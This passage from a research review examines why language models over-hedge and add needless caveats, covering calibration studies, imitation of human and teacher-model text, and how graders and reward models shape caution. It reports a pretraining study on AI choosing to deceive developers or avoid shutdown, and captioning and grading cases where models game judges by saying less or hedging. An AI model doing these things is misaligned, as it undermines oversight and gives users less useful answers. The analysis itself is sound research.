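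Models may use hedges consistently but in a way that people misread. For example, a model could write "perhaps" whenever its samples agree 90% of the time, and readers who knew this could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use no more than one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then averaged the internal confidence behind each expression.

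The averages for different hedges were close together and varied between question sets. The order of expressions from least to most confident seemed stable mainly because the researchers had included "no hedge" as one of them. When they removed it, the correlation between orderings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a model hedges is a better guide to its internal confidence than which hedge it uses.

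Ji and colleagues found that the correlation between semantic entropy and expressed doubt averaged 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.60 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Part of the mismatch comes from how they measured uncertainty. These models mostly expressed doubt by declining to answer, and a model that replies "I don't know" every time has low entropy because its answers are all the same. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the smaller Llama declined 42.8% of the time and the correlation was only 0.05. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that controls how doubtful the wording sounds, so the wording can change separately from the uncertainty.

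### Telling a poor signal from an empty one

The weak link between hedges and errors fits two explanations. The hedges may be a habit that has little to do with uncertainty, as most artefact accounts suggest. Or they may reflect the model's actual uncertainty about its answer, but that uncertainty may be a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models have a poor sense of their own errors. They separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. Attaching "probably" to every answer wouldn't help either.

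One paper reviewed earlier work and found that internal measures of confidence typically reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It also simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedged those answers instead, more than half of its right answers would carry sincere hedges. Frequent hedging on right answers therefore does not by itself show that the hedges are empty.

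The AUROC of 0.56 for hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* is well below that range, which suggests that models have information about their errors that their wording doesn't reflect. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and a three-level label usually separates answers less well than a continuous score.

Studies of other kinds of confidence have found similar results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probability. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a small classical Chinese language model through training and found an internal signal of uncertainty that never appeared in its text.

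To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure the model's internal uncertainty, hedging and accuracy on the same answers. They could sample many answers to each question and compare how often the model hedges when those answers agree and when they don't.

| Explanation | Hedging when samples agree | Hedging when samples disagree | Does agreement predict accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
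| Sincere hedges, good sense of errors | Rare | Common | Well |
| Sincere hedges, poor sense of errors | Rare | Common | Poorly |
| Habit unrelated to uncertainty | About the same | About the same | Either |

The most useful questions for studying over-hedging are those a model answers correctly every time, because if it still hedges on them, its own uncertainty is an unlikely reason. *Wrong with Confidence* planned to repeat its questions but didn't, so its result can't show whether uncertainty or something else explains the hedges. Liu and colleagues had all three measurements, but the models so rarely hedged unprompted that the study is mostly evidence about failures to express doubt. The newest GPT models would be a better subject, since they added so many qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked them to revise papers.

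The same study offers slight evidence that training can weaken the link between decisiveness and confidence. Across sets of questions and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was 0.65 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and -0.09 for its instruction-tuned version. For Tulu 3 8B, it was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning and -0.08 after DPO. However, the correlation was only 0.14 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, and both base models had lower overall scores than their tuned versions. The correlations are also between averages, so they don't show whether the hedge in a given answer matched the model's uncertainty about that answer.

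Training can also strengthen the link between a model's hedges and its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that measures a model's confidence by repeated sampling, adds hedges that match it, and fine-tunes the model on the result. A model trained this way would hedge because of training, but its hedges would still be sincere in the sense used here.

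Repeated sampling can mislead, because a model may appear certain when it repeats the same misconception 20 times or gives the same balanced answer to a contested question each time. Even if the test showed that hedges were unrelated to internal uncertainty, it wouldn't show whether they came from imitation, rewards, written rules or the way a model generates text.

### Distinctions that are true and useless

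These measures can't show whether a distinction is needless. Suppose someone asks how long blue whales live, and the model's answer begins with the statement that whales are mammals, not fish. The statement is true, the model's output would agree with it every time, and its confident wording is justified. The answer would pass every test of calibration, but the distinction doesn't help the person who asked.

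The "optional" contrasts in Peng and colleagues' study and the redundant qualifications in Liao and colleagues' study were needless distinctions. To test whether a distinction is needless, researchers have to remove it and check whether the reader would then believe or do anything different.

Horn's example, in which a model rejects the literal claim and offers a weaker one, needs both kinds of test. An accuracy test can show whether the literal claim was false, but whether the correction was worth making depends on what the user meant and wanted to do with the answer.

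## Imitation of human text and of example answers

Language models learn to write by imitating text, so they may hedge and add caveats because people do. In pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, they imitate a huge collection of mostly human text. In SFT, they imitate a much smaller set of example answers, some of which other chat models wrote. Models could learn different habits from the two sources, so counting hedges on the web doesn't show how common they are in the example answers.

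### How training copies a habit

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over and over. The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty. Suppose that writers hedge with probability $p$ in some kind of passage, and the model expects a hedge with probability $q$. Its average penalty is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

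which is lowest when $q = p$. If writers hedge 30% of the time, a model that expects a hedge 50% of the time has a higher penalty than one that expects 30%, and so does a model that expects 10%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate in its data.

That rate depends on the kind of writing, which the model has to infer from the text so far. For a question $x$, the probability of a hedge $h$ is an average over kinds of writing $g$:

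$$P(h \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,P(h \mid g)$$

Suppose that academic writers hedge in 40% of their answers and encyclopedias in 10%, and that every answer comes from one of these two sources. The answer to "Does coffee dehydrate you?" might have a 20% chance of being academic, which gives it a 16% chance of containing a hedge. For "What does the literature indicate about caffeine intake and hydration status?", the chance of an academic answer might be 80%, which raises the chance of a hedge to 34%. The academic phrasing more than doubles the hedging, although the facts about coffee are the same. A model that predicts well has to come close to these percentages, though it doesn't calculate them explicitly.

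Boggia's counts of "not X but Y" seem to show this kind of selection. He asked the models only for a genre, and across the seven genres where he had human text, both people and the Claude models used the construction most in argument and oratory.

Copying could also explain why hedges are a poor guide to a model's errors. Someone on a forum who writes "I think it's Canberra" is expressing their own doubt. A model trained on many such answers learns how often people are unsure about capitals, which may have little to do with how often the model gets them wrong.

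A model that imitated human text accurately would hedge about as often as people do in the same kind of text. Imitation can explain over-hedging only if the model copies the wrong kind of writing, such as academic caution in reply to a casual question, or if its example answers contained too many qualifications. In the revision task that Liao and colleagues set, GPT-6 Astra added ungrounded qualifications many times as often as the human authors did, so it can't have learned that rate by copying papers like these. Astra was asked to make the text survive peer review, so it might have imitated a more defensive kind of writing, such as authors' replies to reviewers, but nobody has counted the qualifications in those.

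### Hedges in human writing

The companies behind the main chat models don't publish their pretraining text, so Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in public text instead, using 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 research papers and 500 Project Gutenberg books. They took expressions from earlier studies, added more with the help of chat assistants, and had a linguist check the list. Their program subtracted false matches, such as the "possible" in "impossible".

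The mix of expressions and the numbers people use for confidence both varied with the kind of text. "100" was especially common in news articles, which often quote people who say they are 100% certain, while "50" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in research papers.

They then checked whether the expressions that were common in these texts were also common in six commercial models' answers to MMLU questions. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of expressions that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that the rankings put about 67% to 77% of pairs in the same order, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated rankings.

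This is what imitation predicts, but it's weak evidence. Words such as "may" and "could" are common in almost any English text, so two unrelated writers would also show some agreement. The researchers couldn't say whether the models had trained on these texts. The comparison also covers only which expressions models choose, so a model could match the human ranking exactly and still hedge five times as often as people do.

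Comparing languages gives a better test, because speakers of different languages hedge to different degrees. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reviews linguistic research on these differences. According to that research, Japanese speakers tend to use weakeners by default, English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", and German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners.

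The researchers asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in all five languages. Because models rarely express confidence unless asked, each prompt included ten example answers, five certain and five uncertain, with expressions that speakers of the language had supplied. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong.

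GPT-4o broadly followed the norms of each language. Weak expressions made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, compared with 9% in French and 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

Real uncertainty probably doesn't explain these gaps. GPT-4o answered 77.1% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 76.3% in French, yet its share of weak expressions was more than six times as high in Japanese. The example answers don't easily explain the gaps either, since half of the examples in each language expressed uncertainty. Part of the difference might come from the raters, who were different people for each language and agreed only moderately, and least in Mandarin.

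This is fairly good evidence that models copy how people express confidence. It doesn't show whether they learned this from web pages or from example answers, because Japanese example answers would reflect Japanese habits just as Japanese web pages do. The prompts also asked for expressions of confidence, so the percentages describe how GPT-4o words its confidence when asked to express it, not how often it hedges in ordinary use.

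Two conjectures trace hedging and contrast to particular kinds of web text. Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion from 2023 that online forums contain many confident questions followed by hedged answers. If so, a user's question could cue a hedge. Boggia suggests that models learned the "not X but Y" habit from promotional writing, such as advertising copy, motivational posts and product pages, because the construction correlates with engagement there. He calls this "a plausible pressure rather than a measured one".

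Boggia's counts don't settle either conjecture. The Claude models used "not X but Y" 26.4 times per 10,000 words when he asked them for promotional text. That was below their rate in oratory, and he had no human promotional text to compare it with. The models also used the construction less than Stack Exchange users did, but false matches in the human text could account for that gap, so it doesn't show that the models write differently from forum users in this respect.

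### Base models write more like people

If the habit came only from copying the web, base models should show it most clearly, since they have only learned to predict text, and later training should make little difference. Researchers have tested this on many features of grammar and style, but only a few of them concern hedging.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compares human writing with text from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and television and film scripts. They took about 1,000 words from each text, gave the first half to each model, and compared its continuation with the real second half. They discarded texts that any model failed to continue properly, which left 8,290.

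The researchers counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, including passives, nouns made from verbs ("destruction") and hedging phrases ("something like"). The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates on both.

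Vocabulary showed the same pattern, with the base models' word choices the most similar to people's. GPT-4o used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did, which may come from human raters' preferences. A simple statistical classifier could tell the Llama base models' text from human text about 75% of the time. On the tuned models' text, it did nearly as well as more flexible classifiers, which typically reached 93–98%.

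The researchers told the tuned models to continue the text "in the same style, tone, and diction", and gave the base models only the text. The tuned models still departed further from its style than the base models did. The researchers conclude that the choice of pretraining text can't fully explain the difference, and attribute it to human preferences in instruction tuning, whether the change was deliberate or a side effect of other goals.

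*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found much the same when it scored texts on groups of grammatical features that tend to occur together. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall, and davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, also came very close. The researchers say this is partly because davinci-002 was the last model not trained on text written by earlier language models. If they are right, even newer base models may have learned some of their habits from chat models.

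For features such as participial clauses, these results rule out the simple claim that tuned models copy their rates from web text. The base models, which were trained on web text, used these features at roughly human rates, so later training must have moved the tuned models away from those rates. The tuned models could still have copied the new rates from example answers. Llama's tuned versions went through both SFT and preference training, so comparing them with the base models can't separate the effects of the two.

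Hedging may not follow the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used downtoners, words such as "barely" and "nearly" that weaken what follows, more often than people did. All the Llama models, including the base models, used them less often than people did, so tuning didn't create that difference. The researchers say their results agree with another study, in which GPT-4 used fewer markers of confidence and doubt than people did. Neither result suggests that tuning generally makes models hedge more.

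Tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of why models use so many em dashes, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced none in 9,241. Four is too few to rule out chance, but the study is right that fine-tuning can strengthen or suppress whatever tendencies the base model has.

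### Which words tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined where in an answer tuning makes a difference. The chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each step, the study gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chosen token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%.

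The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "must point", as in "I must point out". Many of these begin the kinds of sentences that users complain about. "Remember", for example, typically began a closing reminder. The base model would also have chosen most of the factual words, such as the name of a dog breed.

The predictions of the base and tuned models also agreed more as an answer went on. Given the words "However, it's important to", a base model can finish the caveat because it was trained on enough human text. This suggests that the base model can already write caveats and that tuning mainly changes how often the model begins one.

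A word's rank can stay the same even when its probability changes a lot, though. Suppose a base model starts a closing paragraph with "However" 40% of the time, more often than with any other word, and the tuned model does so 95% of the time. The method would count that position as unchanged, even though the caveat had become more than twice as common.

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models that had only gone through SFT, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. In all three pairs, 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and the lists of frequently affected tokens were similar and included "However" and "cannot". So example answers alone seem enough to make models start more sentences with words like "However".

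Changing only the context can have a similar effect. The researchers gave base models a system prompt and three example answers, which ended with summaries that included safety disclaimers. The strongest base models then matched or beat their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 varied requests. The models date from 2023, but the results show that a few examples can be enough to bring out a style that a base model already knows, as the account of genre and context predicts.

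### Example answers and the models that wrote them

If SFT examples contain many hedges, a model that imitates them should hedge too. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 entries from each of four public collections: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in every collection except Tülu 3, but most markers were neutral or ambiguous in all the collections except Aya.

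This result depends on which words are counted. The list of strengtheners includes "will", "should", "fact" and "evidence", so the "should" in a recipe that says "you should add the eggs" would count as one. The answers might therefore be less confident than the counts suggest. Even so, the counts don't support the idea that public example answers are full of doubt, and they fit better with the findings that earlier chat models hedged too little.

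The counts also leave out most of what Horn complains about, including distinctions and disclaimers such as "consult a doctor". They don't include the private examples that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Developers often train one chat model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation. If the teacher adds a caveat to every medical answer, the student learns to add them too, even if the developers only wanted it to learn the medical knowledge.

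Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, measured how such training changes a student model. They used 52,000 requests that weren't designed to bring out any particular style. Two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, each taught three students: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral.

Training on another model's answers more than doubled the average length of some student models' answers. Their vocabulary diversity changed by up to 16%, and measures of text complexity by around 8%. Student models trained on their own answers changed less and wrote slightly shorter answers.

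The students didn't always become more like their teachers. Llama 2 7B's answers more than doubled in length after it trained on Mixtral's, but Mixtral's also more than doubled after it trained on Llama's. Copying a teacher that wrote longer answers can't explain both increases, so we can't infer a teacher's habits just from its student's.

The researchers didn't measure hedging, but a student model that learns to write longer answers will hedge in more of them, even if its hedging rate per word stays the same.

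They also tried training on only the longest of several answers to each request, and answer length rose by up to 116%. Developers who kept the most careful-looking answers could strengthen caveats in the same way, without reinforcement learning.

Grammatical patterns pass from teacher to student more directly. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–verb, resembled their teachers'. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduced their teachers' typical sequences on new prompts, even after the researchers removed formatting marks that the students might have copied.

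"Not X but Y" is a grammatical pattern of this sort, so it would probably pass from one model to another in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does, or whether a student model picks up hedging from a teacher that hedges a lot.

Some of a model's habits also survive a change of wording. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on new texts, and the differences between models persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. If a model habitually adds caveats, developers who paraphrase its answers before training on them may not remove the caveats.

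The original cause of a habit is harder to find when one model is trained on another's answers. Suppose that preference training makes one model more likely to add caveats, and a second company uses that model's answers for SFT. The second model will add caveats before it has had any preference training. A researcher who studied only the second model would correctly attribute its caveats to imitation, but would miss that the habit began with the first model's preference training. The same could be true of the SFT-only models in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

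Models can differ for reasons other than the content of their training text. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models from scratch and removed the differences between them step by step. They could still tell the models' writing apart, and even the order of the training data left a recognisable trace. A quirk found in only one model may therefore be an accident of its training, but a quirk shared by models from several companies needs a common cause.

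### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test whether a habit comes from pretraining is to change the pretraining text and train the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different behaviour. It tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

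The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. Some questions came from articles, and the added documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for those.

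| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled the pretraining text, so this is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between word counts. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose pretraining text included material about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So the effect of changing about 1% of the pretraining text could survive later training that included more than two million example conversations.

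The study didn't test hedging or distinctions, and choosing between two actions is very different from wording an answer. But the added documents described how AI systems behave, and the models then behaved that way. A base model trained on many descriptions of cautious chatbots, or many jokes about their disclaimers, might similarly learn that an AI assistant is supposed to write that way. Counting hedges in the pretraining text wouldn't reveal this effect, and removing them wouldn't prevent it, because the model would be copying a description of an assistant's style.

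A model's final behaviour is hard to predict from its pretraining text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI made the most bad choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away when the model has been trained on more examples of it. If hedging worked like that, a base model trained on a great deal of cautious writing could become a chat model that hedged less. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment with hedges, perhaps partly because each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

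## Rewards for answers that look careful

Imitation can explain why a model hedges, but it doesn't easily explain why a model would qualify its answers more than the text it learned from. Preference training could explain this. Graders (human raters, reward models or judge models) may slightly favour answers that sound careful, and training would then make such answers much more common.

It isn't clear that graders prefer answers that look careful. In the most direct tests, they mark down expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure". Most of the evidence for such a preference is about features that often accompany qualifications, such as length and vagueness.

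### How a slight preference grows

Recall that preference training ideally multiplies the odds of a hedged answer over a plain one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward for hedging and $\beta$ the penalty weight. If a share $s$ of a model's answers to some question start out hedged and the rest are plain, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{s\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1-s)}$$

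If 30% of answers start out hedged, hedged answers earn 0.5 more reward ($\Delta = 0.5$) and $\beta$ is 0.25, the hedged share rises to about 76%. If they earn 0.5 less, it falls to about 5%. Training can therefore make a model hedge most of the time or almost never, depending on which answers the graders prefer.

The reward gap comes from comparisons. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

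$$P(\text{hedged answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to judges who prefer the hedged answer 62% of the time. More generally, if they prefer it a share $q$ of the time, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and training multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The same arithmetic applies to DPO, which treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, the scaled change in an answer's log-probability, as that answer's reward. Puri and Prakash (2026) ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of how reward models go wrong. At that setting, training on the choices of judges who preferred hedged answers 52% of the time would raise the share of hedged answers from 30% to 49%, and a 62% preference would raise it to about 98%.

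If the hedged answer wins every comparison, a larger gap always fits a little better, so no gap fits best. Huang and colleagues blame this unlimited growth for some of the errors that preference-trained models make with near certainty. When they capped the growth in training Mistral-7B, such errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. If the answer with more qualifications always won, training could likewise push a model towards qualifying everything, until the developers stopped training.

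Real reward scores have no common scale. In Puri and Prakash's study, one reward model separated sound from harmful advice by 37 points on average, but by about 3 points after brief further training on polite answers. A reward gap of 0.5 could therefore be large for one reward model and negligible for another.

### When a grader makes hedging pay

A grader may reward hedging without any liking for hedges, simply because it punishes confident mistakes. Suppose it gives a plain right answer 1 point, a plain wrong answer −2, a hedged right answer 0.8 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5. If the answer has a chance $c$ of being right, the average scores are

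$$\text{plain: } c - 2(1-c) = 3c - 2 \qquad \text{hedged: } 0.8c - 0.5(1-c) = 1.3c - 0.5$$

The hedged answer scores higher whenever $c$ is below about 88%. In general, if a hedge costs $a$ points on a right answer and saves $b$ points on a wrong one, it pays when

$$c < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

| Grader | Plain, right | Plain, wrong | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Hedging scores higher when the chance of being right is |
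|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes confident errors | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | below 88% |
| The same, but hedges are free | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | below 100% |
| Checks only right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never (the scores are equal) |
| User of a trivia assistant | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | below 50% |

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set out how an unbiased reward model should rank answers, from best to worst: plain and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, plain and wrong. The grader in the first row follows that order, yet it rewards hedging on answers that are right 87% of the time, because its penalty for a confident error is too large compared with its penalty for hedging.

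The problem is worse if the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose it is right 85% of the time. Under the first grader, it scores an average of 0.605 points per answer if it hedges everything and 0.55 if it hedges nothing, so training would favour hedging every answer, even to easy questions. A model that could identify its likely errors well would score higher by hedging only the doubtful answers.

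The last row comes from a game in which Zhou and colleagues asked people trivia questions and showed them an assistant's answers. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. If players rely on plain answers and look up hedged ones, a hedge helps them only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. A model trained by the first grader would also hedge answers that are 50% to 88% likely to be right, which these players would do better to accept. In medicine, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a search, the best threshold for hedging would be higher than 50%.

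The same game gives some reason to punish false confidence more than needless doubt, though only 25 people played each version. Among the first 20 answers, the assistant in one version sounded certain about five wrong ones, and in another it sounded doubtful about five right ones. In both versions, it worded the remaining 30 answers with appropriate confidence. Players with the doubtful assistant did worse at first, getting 66% of their decisions right compared with 76% for players with the overconfident one. But they later reached 98%, while the other group reached only 86%.

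Right-or-wrong grading, by contrast, can reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models that are identical except that, when unsure, one says so and the other guesses. If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models work this way, and that optimising models for those tests may therefore encourage confident guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

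Right-or-wrong grading discourages admitting ignorance. It also discourages vague answers, since "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the marking scheme requires a date. But it doesn't discourage caveats around a correct answer, because a marker who checks only for the right date will ignore any disclaimer that follows it.

A model can score higher by replacing a claim with a weaker one, as in Horn's example, if the grader deducts points for falsehoods. "Most swans are white" is true whenever "all swans are white" is true, and may be true when it isn't. If the grader gives no credit for the stronger claim, the weaker one never scores less on average and often scores more. Such a grader would reward the weaker claim even when the original was correct.

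### Captions that make fewer claims

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a training experiment in which something like this happened. The researchers trained a version of the vision model Qwen3-VL to write long descriptions of images, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored them. A good description had to include the important details without inventing any.

When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced invented details. But the judge was also rewarding captions for saying less, so they became much shorter and left out more of what was in the image. This effect was strongest when the judge had no other caption for comparison. In that version, the model's score for reporting the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 on a public test.

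The researchers' own method had the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then check each one against the image. They could then choose how heavily to punish serious errors:

| Weights for minor, medium and severe errors | Invented details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

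With heavier penalties for severe errors, the model invented less and omitted more. The researchers changed only the penalties, so this is good evidence that a grader's penalties can set how cautious a model becomes.

They also expected that a model might avoid errors with phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B". They told the judge to count a hedge as an error if the image clearly supported a definite claim, and added a separate penalty:

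$$R \leftarrow R\cdot\exp\bigl(-k\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\bigr)$$

$R$ is the reward, $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. If $k$ were 0.1 and the allowance were 2, a caption with five ambiguous phrases would lose about a quarter of its reward.

The penalty is evidence that developers see hedging as a way to game a judge, but the researchers write only that a model "may" hedge for this reason. The effect they measured was that the model left out details. Leaving out a doubtful detail and writing "possibly a red awning" are both ways to avoid a penalty for being wrong, but only the second is hedging.

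### Graders that mark down doubt

Direct tests of hedging mostly count against the idea that hedges are rewarded for looking careful. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each paired with the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for those that expressed doubt.

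If these scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain openings and weakeners would mean raters preferred the plain ones 99.7% of the time. The raters had no such strong preference. In the four sets of comparisons used to train the reward model, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected texts. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

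From these figures, when only one of two texts contained a weakener, raters chose that text at most about 47% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that disadvantage would be enough to cut hedging from 30% of answers to about 12%. But raters may have been reacting to errors rather than hedges, since hedged answers are more often wrong.

Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the wording. They tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader on a public ranking of reward models. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Each answer appeared in a plain version ("The answer is...") and in one that began "I'm not entirely sure".

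All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the right answer made them 22.6% less accurate, on average, at scoring it above a wrong one. In terms of the threshold formula, hedging lost points on right answers without reducing the penalty for wrong ones, so it could never improve the score.

The researchers then found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The adjusted models preferred plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had ranked wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. So these models contained information about when to hedge, but a general penalty for expressing doubt had outweighed it.

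Numerical confidence gives a similar result. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers that people had already compared. Reward models consistently preferred an answer with a high score to the identical answer with a low one, whether people had chosen or rejected it. Preference-trained models also reported higher confidence on multiple-choice questions than their SFT-only versions did. Correcting the reward for this bias made the trained models' confidence match their accuracy better, which suggests that the reward was a cause of the overconfidence. These scores don't measure hedging, though, because a model could report high confidence and still fill its answer with caveats.

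Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in wording between stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the model trained by reinforcement learning did the reverse. The Llama 2 chat models differed from their base versions in the same way, though they had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the prompts asked them to express their confidence.

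Together, these studies are strong evidence that open reward models penalise a model for expressing doubt about its own short answer. They don't cover disclaimers, needless distinctions or weaker versions of a claim. They also can't show what OpenAI and Anthropic reward today, because both companies keep their graders private.

### Length, vagueness and politeness

A grader could penalize expressions of doubt and still encourage qualifications by rewarding features that come with them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time. For each feature, they compared people's choices on 100 pairs of answers with those of four reward models and three commercial judge models.

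The graders disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons across the five features. The reward models preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time. On vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judge models also differed from people most on length and vagueness.

"Vagueness" here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. The example is a list stating that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. It contains no hedges, so preferring it isn't the same as preferring hedging. But the researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. If so, raters would have the same reason to favour hedges and weaker claims.

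Qualifications may explain part of the results for length. In the sample pair, regular exercise "improves cardiovascular health" in the short answer. In the longer one, people who exercise "may experience" better cardiovascular function, "particularly" with aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. The rewriting added a hedge and two restrictions. If many of the pairs were like this, the graders were choosing between a qualified claim and a plain one, not between long and short versions of the same claim.

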